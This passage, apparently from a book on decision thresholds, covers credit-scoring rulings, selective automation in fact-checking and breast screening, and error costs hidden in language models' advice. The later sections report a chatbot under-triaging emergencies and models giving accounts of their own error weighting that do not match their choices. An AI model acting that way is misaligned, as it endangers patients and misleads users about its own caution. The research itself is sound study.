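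Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) argues that the technology finds wanted people efficiently and is often less intrusive than other tactics. But the law sets no standard for how well a system must perform, so each force decides for itself how to ensure that its own performs well. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, says police in England and Wales are "really just marking their own homework", according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The UK Government's consultation, *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition*, proposes a new body that could set and enforce standards. If that body could also approve changes to a threshold, a police force would have to give reasons before lowering one.

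### When a credit score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay their debts and sells it to lenders. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

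The outcome depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

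On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the probability that someone will repay can itself be an automated decision, if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how the credit agency SCHUFA had calculated the score, but not from SCHUFA.

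Jeffrey thought that an adviser who gives only a probability leaves the decision to someone else. Under the ruling, that depends on how the recipient uses the probability. A bank that weighs the score against an applicant's savings and job makes its own decision. If another bank refuses everyone who scores below 90%, SCHUFA may have made an automated decision about the same applicant by sending the same score.

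The ruling seems unfair to SCHUFA in one respect, because the second bank chose the 90% cut-off. A bank with a cut-off of 80% would have lent to an applicant whose score was 85%, and SCHUFA can't correct a bank's cut-off if it is too strict. The ruling makes more sense as a rule about explanations than as a rule about who weighs the consequences of lending or refusing. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know how SCHUFA arrived at 85% and why the bank required 90%, and neither company can explain both.

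The Court said more about explanations in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. Showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be acceptable. That is most useful if the customer also knows the cut-off. Learning that a longer credit history would have raised a score from 85% to 88% is little help to someone who doesn't know whether 88% would have been enough.

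In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. A company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the same decision. People would keep the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the result. The European Parliament and the Council must agree on a text before the change takes effect. The UK, which inherited the GDPR, has already relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act's test is whether a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision, which is similar to the question of whether a lender drew strongly on a score.

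Both tests are hard to apply, because agreement with a score isn't the same as influence. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched 70% of the recommendations the judge never saw and about 76% of those the judge did see, so an inspector who looked only at the second group would greatly overestimate the tool's influence. In Kentucky, an inspector could underestimate it. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time, yet Albright found that the recommendation had changed many decisions.

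A regulator could use the Dane County method by asking a lender to have its staff decide a random sample of applications without the credit score. The regulator could then compare the refusals with those in similar applications where staff saw the score. If staff refuse similar applicants either way, they are making the decisions themselves, but if the refusals change when staff see the score, the score is determining them, even if a loan officer always decides under the lender's rules.

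## Letting the AI decide clear cases and people decide the rest

A lender can automatically approve applicants with credit scores above one cut-off, automatically refuse those below a lower one, and leave the rest to its loan officers. This is called selective automation.

### Where to put the two cut-offs

A person should decide a case only if they are likely to do better than the AI would alone. Suppose first that a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. If the AI gives a calibrated probability of x, an automatic yes is right with probability x and an automatic no with probability 1 − x. Write V(x) for the share of cases that people get right when the AI's probability is x. The rule is then

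automatic yes if x is greater than both V(x) and 1 − x

automatic no if 1 − x is greater than both V(x) and x

a person in all other cases

For example, letting people decide makes the result worse if they get 80% of cases right when the AI's probability is 90%, but improves it if they get 65% right when the AI's probability is 55%.

When one mistake is worse than the other, the organisation needs to know how many of the person's errors are false alarms, as well as V(x). It can then use Pauker and Kassirer's formulas for medical tests, with the person in place of the test. Se becomes the share of real cases the person catches, and Sp the share of other cases the person clears. The testing threshold becomes the lower cut-off, and the test-treatment threshold becomes the upper one.

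People's time also costs money, so fewer cases are worth sending to them. Research on *learning to defer*, in which a system learns which cases to hand over, accounts for this cost. Gao and colleagues count the harm from any AI error when a case is automated, and the harm from any remaining error plus the price of asking the person when it is deferred. A scan should therefore go to a radiologist only if the radiologist would reduce the expected harm by more than their time is worth.

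### Measuring where people do better

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured V(x) in a fact-checking experiment. The figures here come from the August 2026 version. In the first stage, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. Each statement came with a calibrated probability that it was true, which the researchers derived from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, when the experiment took place.

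Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had followed the AI (73.3%). But they did much better than the AI on some statements and much worse on others. When the AI put the probability that a statement was true at 50%, people got 62% of the statements right. When the probability was below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI. The most accurate arrangement is therefore to have the AI classify statements as false below 33% and true above 69%, and let people decide the rest.

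Once V(x) is known, it can also predict the accuracy of untested arrangements, assuming that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, if the AI tells someone only that a statement belongs to a group of which 57% are true, they should be as accurate as if it had given that particular statement a 57% probability.

The second stage tested those predictions on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. For statements the AI decided alone, the researchers used its known accuracy.

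| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automation, and people see the AI's probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automation, and people judge the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

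Automation with disclosure was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than showing people the probability and letting them decide every case. It was also 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so involving people helped. But in the loan-specialist experiment, the AI did better alone. Automation also reduced the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20.

However, showing people the AI's probability for the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Those probabilities are all fairly close to 50%, so they give people little information. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI rather than having both work on the same statement.

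The least accurate prediction was for people without AI, who did 1.6 points better than expected, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also easier for people. These participants got 69% of all statements right, but only about 64% of those in the uncertain range. An organisation that judges its staff by their record on all cases will therefore overestimate how well they will do once the AI decides the easy ones.

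People did badly on the AI's confident cases mainly because they overrated their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI would add only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier experiment, by contrast, gave the AI's evidence too little weight.

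A designer might try to correct people's under-response by exaggerating the AI's probabilities, for example by showing 100% whenever the true figure is 75% or more. If people took these figures at face value, the expected accuracy would be 74.7%. But people would eventually learn what the exaggerated figures meant, and accuracy would then be 73.3%, slightly worse than with honest figures.

### What a better model leaves for people

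The same V(x) can show what happens when the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on a random sample of 5,000 of the statements. The GPT-4o figures differ slightly from those above because they cover only this sample.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
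| Selective automation with disclosure | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Selective automation was more than two points better than full automation with GPT-4o, but with Sol the difference is less than half a point. People would still decide about one statement in seven, but most of those have probabilities close to 33% or 69%, where people and the AI are about equally accurate. Letting people decide everything with Sol's help would be more than three points worse than using Sol alone.

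Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than these figures. The researchers checked 20 of the answers counted as its errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. But the participants were members of the public checking facts that Sol could also look up. Where people know something the AI can't find out, V(x) will be higher and more cases should go to them.

### Breast screening with fewer readings

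Breast screening suits selective automation because radiologists read huge numbers of mammograms and most show no cancer. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), known as the PRAIM study, covered 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. An AI system from the company Vara tagged 57% of the mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alerted the radiologist if they had just judged the mammogram to be normal. Radiologists still read every mammogram. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if nobody had read the ones tagged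 normal.

| Per 1,000 women | Without AI | With AI | With AI, normal-tagged mammograms unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Women recalled | 38.3 | 37.4 | 32.6 |

Leaving those mammograms unread would have reduced the reading work by 57%. But the comparison wasn't randomised, because radiologists chose when to use the AI software. Some used it for mammograms tagged normal and switched to other software for the rest, so the researchers adjusted for this statistically. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, so finding them may lead to some needless treatment.

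The MASAI trial in Sweden provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram that the AI put in the highest of ten risk levels, and one radiologist read each of the others. The AI also marked suspicious areas. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group and had 44% less reading to do.

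More detection is useful only if it finds cancers that would otherwise cause harm, so the trial's main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out an increase of 20% or more, which was the trial's test of safety. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

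The trial is good evidence for letting AI decide how much attention a mammogram gets. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test what happens when no person looks.

### Who set the cut-offs for "normal"

The cut-offs in the German study were part of Vara's product. They were based on past German screening data and meant to tag about 60% of mammograms as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. A target of 60% sets the cut-off indirectly, as Virginia's 25% target for offenders did.

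In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the system had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. If nobody had read those mammograms, 1,885 women would have avoided a needless recall, and 20 cancers would have gone undetected until the next screening or until symptoms appeared. As a rough estimate counting only these effects, leaving the mammograms unread at this cut-off is better if a missed cancer is less than 94 times as bad as a needless recall.

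Reasonable people could disagree about that. The 2% referral standard (a ratio of 49) favours automation, while a 1% standard (a ratio of 99) narrowly favours having radiologists read everything. The time this takes them could decide the matter. At the study's average of 39 seconds per reading, reading these mammograms twice takes about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours for each of the 20 cancers.

A cut-off can also become unsuitable when the cases or scores differ from those used to choose it. When 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service ran Google's mammography system without letting it affect care, the mix of cases and scores differed enough from the earlier data that the cut-off needed recalibrating, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026).

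In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue that the AI's confidence shouldn't be the only criterion for automation. They would let the AI report a result on its own when it is confident the result is normal, but would show a clinician the results it is confident are abnormal, because more depends on them. They would also send people the kinds of cases the AI is known to get wrong, and cases where the patient's history makes a normal result doubtful. Developers and clinicians would write these criteria together for each tool.

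This amounts to setting the upper cut-off at 100%, so that the AI never gives an automatic yes. It protects patients from treatment that no clinician has approved. But every mistake the AI makes alone is then a missed disease, which is often the worse kind, so the lower cut-off matters to patients too.

### Separate judgements and a tie-break

A person and the AI can instead each judge every case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The arrangement was more accurate than AI advice in all ten, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points.

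The gain came from cases where the first person was wrong and the AI was right. People adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person acting as tie-breaker agreed with the AI 71% of the time. The arrangement did worse when the AI was wrong. People rejected incorrect advice 80% of the time, but the tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because people and the AI tend to find the same cases difficult. Overall accuracy still rose because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

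These results come from recombining answers that people had already given. A real tie-breaker would know that the first person and the AI had disagreed, and might decide differently. Eisemann and colleagues do describe some evidence from practice. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist and an AI system found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

The advantage shrinks as the AI improves. If a person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

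a × h + a × (1 − h) × h + (1 − a) × h × h

The three terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with it, and where both people are right and the AI is wrong. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the result is 82.6%, better than either alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the result is 86.8%, worse than the AI alone. With people at 70%, the AI does better alone once its accuracy exceeds about 84%. Sol has already passed the equivalent threshold for fact-checking.

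A tie-break also needs more staff. One person has to judge every case, and a second was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In return, at least one person has independently reached every final decision, which isn't true of selective automation. But somebody still has to choose the threshold for the AI's vote.

### Guarantees for automated answers

An organisation may want proof that automated answers are good enough before it stops checking them. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) offers a statistical guarantee for a system in which one AI model answers a question and another scores the answer. If the score is too low, the first model tries again, up to a set number of attempts. The system releases an answer if it scores high enough and sends the question to an expert if none does.

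The organisation first chooses the highest error rate it will accept among released answers, say 5%. Its experts then check a sample of the answers that each possible rule would release. If a rule's true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in 45 answers would be 0.95 to the power of 45, or about 10%. If there were only one rule to test, 45 correct answers in a row would therefore justify approving it with 90% confidence. With several rules, the test has to be stricter, because each extra rule adds another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. The last step is to pick the approved rule that automates the most work.

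In a test on questions about financial reports, the system automated an average of only 2.5% of questions after 1,000 expert checks, and 24% after 5,000. About 1.2% of the answers it released were wrong. High scores from the second model were a poor guide on their own to whether an answer was safe to release. Simpler rules that relied on repeated high scores, without any expert checks, automated 77% to 87% of the questions, but 5.7% to 8.2% of their answers were wrong.

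The number of checks needed depends heavily on how far the true error rate is below the limit. In simulations with a limit of 10%, 600 checks were enough when the true rate was 5%, but 16,300 were needed when it was 9%. The guarantee assumes that the AI stays the same and that new questions resemble those in the sample, which wasn't the case for the mammograms in the UK.

The 5% limit counts every error equally, but a lender might accept wrong refusals more readily than wrong approvals. Under a single limit, most of the errors could still be wrong approvals. The lender could set separate limits for automatic approvals and automatic refusals, but it would then need enough expert checks for each.

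### Which cases are clear depends on the costs

The main objection to selective automation is that the AI makes most of the decisions using a weighting of false positives against false negatives that someone chose in advance. In the fact-checking experiment, both errors counted equally, because Agarwal and colleagues set out to maximise the number of correct answers. With that goal, GPT-4o would decide 54% of the statements and Sol 86%. The people who handle the rest may disagree with the weighting, but they can't correct decisions they never see.

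Suppose a website uses selective automation to remove false claims, and its human checkers are right about two-thirds of both true and false claims. If removing a true claim is as bad as leaving up a false one, the cut-offs are 33% and 67%, close to those in the experiment. The website then decides that removing a true claim is five times as bad as leaving up a false one. Pauker and Kassirer's formulas give these new cut-offs.

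| Chance that the claim is false | Mistakes equally bad | Removing a true claim five times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Leave up automatically | Below 33% | Below 71% |
| Ask a checker | 33% to 67% | 71% to 91% |
| Remove automatically | Above 67% | Above 91% |

The upper cut-off rises from 67% to 91%, and the lower one rises by even more. At the first cost ratio, the system automatically removes a claim with a 70% chance of being false, but at the second it automatically leaves the claim up. No checker sees the claim in either case. The website should measure its checkers' accuracy again after the change, because they will probably become more reluctant to remove claims, which would shift the cut-offs further.

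The objection is weaker for better models, because they give more probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The website would remove a claim with a 99% chance of being false at either cost ratio in the table. This suggests automating only the cases in which every reasonable cost ratio leads to the same decision. If reasonable people's ratios lay between the two in the table, the website would automatically leave up claims with less than a 33% chance of being false, remove those with more than a 91% chance, and send the rest to human checkers. That would take more of the checkers' time, but the AI would no longer decide cases that depend on whose values it applies.

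If an organisation does want to use a single cost ratio, it should be able to change it without going back to the developer. Gao and colleagues propose a method that would allow this. It trains one model of how people and the AI perform together, then works out which cases to defer for whatever error and staff costs the organisation supplies. It also accounts for how people's answers change with the way the system displays the AI's output. So far, the researchers have tested it on simulated human responses and existing datasets.

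People should still check a random sample of the automated decisions, regardless of who sets the cut-offs or who is liable. The 20 cancers among the German mammograms tagged normal were found only because radiologists were still reading those scans.

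## The error costs hidden in language models' recommendations

The developers of the German mammography software chose its cut-offs and could tell a clinic what they were. A general-purpose chatbot's yes-or-no answers also depend on cut-offs, but for most questions nobody has chosen them. Suppose a parent describes a child's stomach pain and asks whether to go to hospital. The chatbot estimates an 8% chance of an emergency but tells the parent only "yes". If it would have answered "no" at 4%, its cut-off lies between 4% and 8%. That implies a weighting, which the parent isn't shown, in which a missed emergency is between 11.5 and 24 times as bad as a wasted trip.

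### Working out the costs from the choices

Researchers can estimate this weighting from a model's answers alone. They ask for a probability and a recommendation in separate conversations, without mentioning costs or actions in the probability question, and then look for the error costs that best explain the recommendations over many cases. Yamin and colleagues did this for emergency triage. Economists call the values implied by someone's choices *revealed preferences*, and *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to medical diagnosis by language models.

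If a model always recommended action above one probability and never below it, that probability would be its threshold. Real models are less consistent, particularly in borderline cases, so the researchers fit a curve. With two options, it is

chance of recommending action = 1 / (1 + e^(A − H))

Here A = (1 − p) × cFP is the expected cost of acting, H = p × cFN is the expected cost of holding back, and e is about 2.718. The chance is 50% when A and H are equal, which is when p is at the usual threshold of cFP / (cFP + cFN).

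Suppose the best-fitting costs are 2 for a false alarm and 18 for a miss, which gives a threshold of 10%. The model would then recommend action in 27% of cases where the probability is 5%, half of those where it is 10%, and 88% of those where it is 20%. Costs of 20 and 180 would give the same threshold, but the model would hardly ever recommend action at 5%. So the threshold depends on the ratio of the costs, and their size shows only how consistently the model applies that threshold.

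The method assumes that a model's stated probability is a good summary of whatever drives its choice. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by asking nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For the best models, the answer to one direct question about the probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined did. For weak models, it predicted them much less well, so the error costs fitted to those models' choices are less meaningful.

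The probability can also change from one conversation to the next. In the two models that Smolin and Wilder examined more closely, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, about half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case came from the line of reasoning it happened to start with. Someone whose case is close to the threshold could therefore get opposite recommendations from the same model.

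### Good medical knowledge with a bad threshold

Ashwin Ramaswamy and others tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that came out in early 2026, on emergency triage. It failed to send patients to hospital in more than half of the clear emergencies. It advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two.

In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues reused the test cases to find out whether the underlying model lacked medical knowledge, which is the obvious explanation, or had the wrong threshold. They compared the service's published answers with those of several models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly runs the service. The main comparison used 64 emergencies and 512 other cases.

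All the models ranked the cases well, scoring between 0.95 and 0.99 on the ranking measure used for the sepsis models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They differed in how readily they recommended hospital. ChatGPT Health recommended it for about 48% of the emergencies and, needlessly, for about 10% of the other patients. By default, the other model families recommended it for 94% to 100% of the emergencies and 12% to 28% of the other patients.

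Even the worst combination of those figures, 94% and 28%, would mean about 29 more emergencies found than with ChatGPT Health, and about 92 more needless trips to hospital. ChatGPT Health's answers would be better only if a missed emergency were less than about three times as bad as a needless trip. Few doctors or patients would accept such a low ratio for something like respiratory failure.

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. But ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. No single threshold can account for that gap, so the weight given to each error can't fully explain the results. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the service's instructions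 and safeguards, and the version originally tested is no longer available.

The main comparison also rests on only four distinct emergencies. The test used 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and sex, for a total of 64. Yamin and colleagues repeated the analysis with a broader definition that counted 640 of 1,248 cases as emergencies, including many that doctors had found borderline. The models ranked these emergencies less well, but stating the costs still led GPT-5-mini to send roughly 30% more of them to hospital, with slightly more needless referrals.

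### Asking the model what its costs are

In their diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues tested whether it is useful to ask a chatbot how it weighs a missed disease against a false alarm. They gave four models cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying, and each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision. They then measured how often each model's decision matched the best one, given the probability the model stated and a particular set of costs.

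| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' accounts of how they weighed errors predicted their decisions poorly. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, picking one of the three options at random would have matched the decision more often than predicting it from the model's account. The models often said a missed disease was much worse, relative to a false alarm, than their choices implied. A user who relied on such an account would expect more caution than the model would show.

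The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions, but a model that described its weighting accurately should have scored nearly as well. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general raised Llama's score to 60.4% but lowered DeepSeek's to 32.4%.

The last column of the table comes from prompts that included the probability the model had given in an earlier conversation. With that probability, the model's decisions fitted a single set of costs much better, but the costs were different from before. In some tasks, the models deferred almost every decision when the prompt had no probability, as though deferring had no cost, and made more diagnoses themselves when it included one. Even supplying the correct probability changed the implied costs as well as the facts available to the model. A hospital that adds a risk score to its chatbot's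 prompt should therefore measure the chatbot's implied costs again.

### Telling the model what costs to use

A user or hospital that knows its own error costs can state them in the prompt. In the diagnosis study, this only partly worked. The fitted costs usually moved towards the stated costs, but some stopped short, some went too far, and a minority moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up close to the stated costs, and DeepSeek R1 was the most likely to move away from them.

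The triage study tested newer models with seven cost ratios, ranging from a missed emergency counting as a hundredth as bad as a needless referral to counting as a hundred times as bad. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely, even with minimal reasoning, and so did the DeepSeek V4 models when they used reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted their recommendations in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted theirs when they answered without reasoning. A hospital therefore needs to test whether its model follows a stated ratio before relying on the model.

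The wording of an instruction can also affect a model's decision. Smolin and Wilder gave models three versions of the same decision. One stated a threshold of 10%, another made a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the third offered a bet that wins nine points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. In all three, someone who wants the best average result should act once the probability reaches 10%. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet. Earlier work by Arka Pal and others had found that models' actions were inconsistent with their stated beliefs. But in Smolin and Wilder's study, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models examined in detail, came closest to the instructed thresholds, and the wording had almost no effect on its decisions.

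The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5, date from mid-2026. If the pattern continues, later models should follow stated costs more closely, but the Claude models' damped response shows that a capable model won't necessarily do so.

Small models have a more basic problem, which is that their decisions often contradict their own probabilities. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues tested six Gemma and Qwen models with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters. Organisations use models of this size when data can't leave their own computers, or when a larger model would be too slow or expensive. The cases covered 20 areas, including finance, medicine and equipment failure, and each prompt stated the costs of both kinds of error. When the models answered directly, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability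 given in the same answer. For example, a model might put a student's chance of dropping out at 30% and decide against offering support, even though the stated costs made support worthwhile above 9%.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this error to 5–8% for three of the larger models. The error stayed between 15% and 50% for the other models, whether they were asked to reason step by step or given a worked example.

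The probabilities themselves also changed when the prompt mentioned the stakes. Under direct prompting, they moved 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain, although the evidence was the same. If a model raises its estimate because a miss would do serious harm, a user who then applies a low threshold counts that harm twice, as the council did when it mistook the frost model's weighted output for a probability. It is safer to ask for the probability first, in a prompt that doesn't mention the stakes.

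Even a model that follows a stated ratio exactly applies it to its own probabilities, and in the triage study most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. Suppose a hospital considers a missed emergency five times as bad as a needless referral, so it wants to refer anyone with at least a 17% chance of an emergency. Its records show that among patients to whom the model gives a 40% chance, only about 17% have an emergency. If the hospital tells the model to use a ratio of five, the model will start referring patients when its own estimate reaches 17%, although their true risk is below that.

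Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off from a sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed. This hospital would find that a cut-off of 40% on the model's scale suits its values. The hospital could apply that cut-off to the model's probabilities, or tell the model to use a ratio of 1.5, which gives the same cut-off. It would have to recheck the cut-off if the model or the mix of patients changed.

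### Noticing that a cost is missing

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice never state any error costs. A model that needs these costs should detect when they are missing, and Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the six small models could do this. Half of the problems gave both costs, and the rest left out one or both. An irrelevant sentence of similar length replaced each missing cost so that the prompt's length wouldn't reveal the gap. In the student example, a note that the intervention takes about 45 minutes replaced the cost of unnecessary support.

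The models had to identify which costs were missing, if any. When they answered directly, untrained models were right on only 11% to 43% of the problems. A model that always answered "nothing is missing" would have scored 50%. Step-by-step reasoning or a worked example helped the larger models, but none got above 87%.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised the score to at least 93% for five of the six models. But the fine-tuned models still made the wrong decision on 12% to 27% of the problems that gave both costs. Checking for missing costs in the same answer seemed to make the decision harder. So the researchers used one fine-tuned model to check for missing costs and passed complete problems to a second, trained only to make decisions.

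An answer counted as correct if it identified what was missing or, when nothing was missing, made the right decision. No untrained model scored above 30% when it answered directly, and the best reached about 70% with reasoning or a worked example. The two-model system scored 88% to 99% with five of the six models. With the sixth, Gemma 4 E2B, one trained model did about as well as two.

These scores measure whether a model's decisions follow from its probabilities, not whether the probabilities are right. The researchers trained each model to keep its original estimate, so a model that gave 5% for an event with a true chance of 50% could still get full marks. The skill of deciding from probabilities transferred better to new subjects than to new ways of presenting the costs. Models trained to answer directly got 16% to 43% of decisions wrong when the costs came in a form unlike any in the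 training examples.

A chatbot can ask about an error cost that the user hasn't given. The parent with the sick child may not be able to give a cost ratio, but could say how far away the hospital is and who would look after the other children. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system either ask about the user's priorities or apply a default that favours safety and say so clearly. In an emergency, the default is better than a long questionnaire. The chatbot could tell the parent to go to the hospital now, and that it gives this advice whenever the chance of an emergency is above 5%.

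### Setting a confidence target

A user may also want to decide how sure a model must be before it answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose putting a confidence target, t, in the prompt. The instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident". A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points.

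The penalty makes the target the break-even point. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1 and a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9. At 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.

Kalai and colleagues designed this scoring method for the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess can only help, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. Ideally, the penalty for a mistake would reflect the harm it does, but that depends on the question and the user, so the researchers allow arbitrary confidence targets as long as the prompt states them. They use *behavioural calibration*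 to mean that a model answers when its chance of being right is above the target and otherwise admits that it doesn't know. Testers can check for this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets.

A user could put the same instruction in an ordinary prompt. It suits factual questions, such as the date of a treaty, where every wrong answer is about equally harmful, but not the parent's question. If a model puts the chance of an emergency at 8%, it is 92% confident that there isn't one, so with a target of 90% it should answer "no". But a parent who considers a missed emergency 19 times as bad as a wasted trip should go to hospital at anything above 5%. Raising the target to 95% would only change the answer to "I don't know". The parent needs to state how much worse one mistake is than the other, which a single confidence target can't express.

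Models also have to follow the confidence target. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* Models gained one point for a right answer, lost between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong one, and scored zero for declining to answer. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. But the models almost never declined, even at the highest penalties, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

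The researchers then applied the correct threshold themselves, using the confidence each model had stated. When the penalty was 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17.

Every model still scored below zero, so the user would have done better if the models had declined every question. The remaining losses came from overconfidence. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% and differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. Applying the threshold outside the model solves the problem of models not following instructions, but it can't make up for a badly wrong probability.

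These models did not adjust their answers to penalties for being wrong, while those in the triage study mostly adjusted theirs to the consequences of wrong referrals. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller or older models. The task may also matter, because benchmarks that reward guessing train a model to give some answer but don't favour "go to hospital" over "stay at home".

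### What OpenAI's rules leave open

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, announced in May 2024, included "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviours. In its announcement of the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions".

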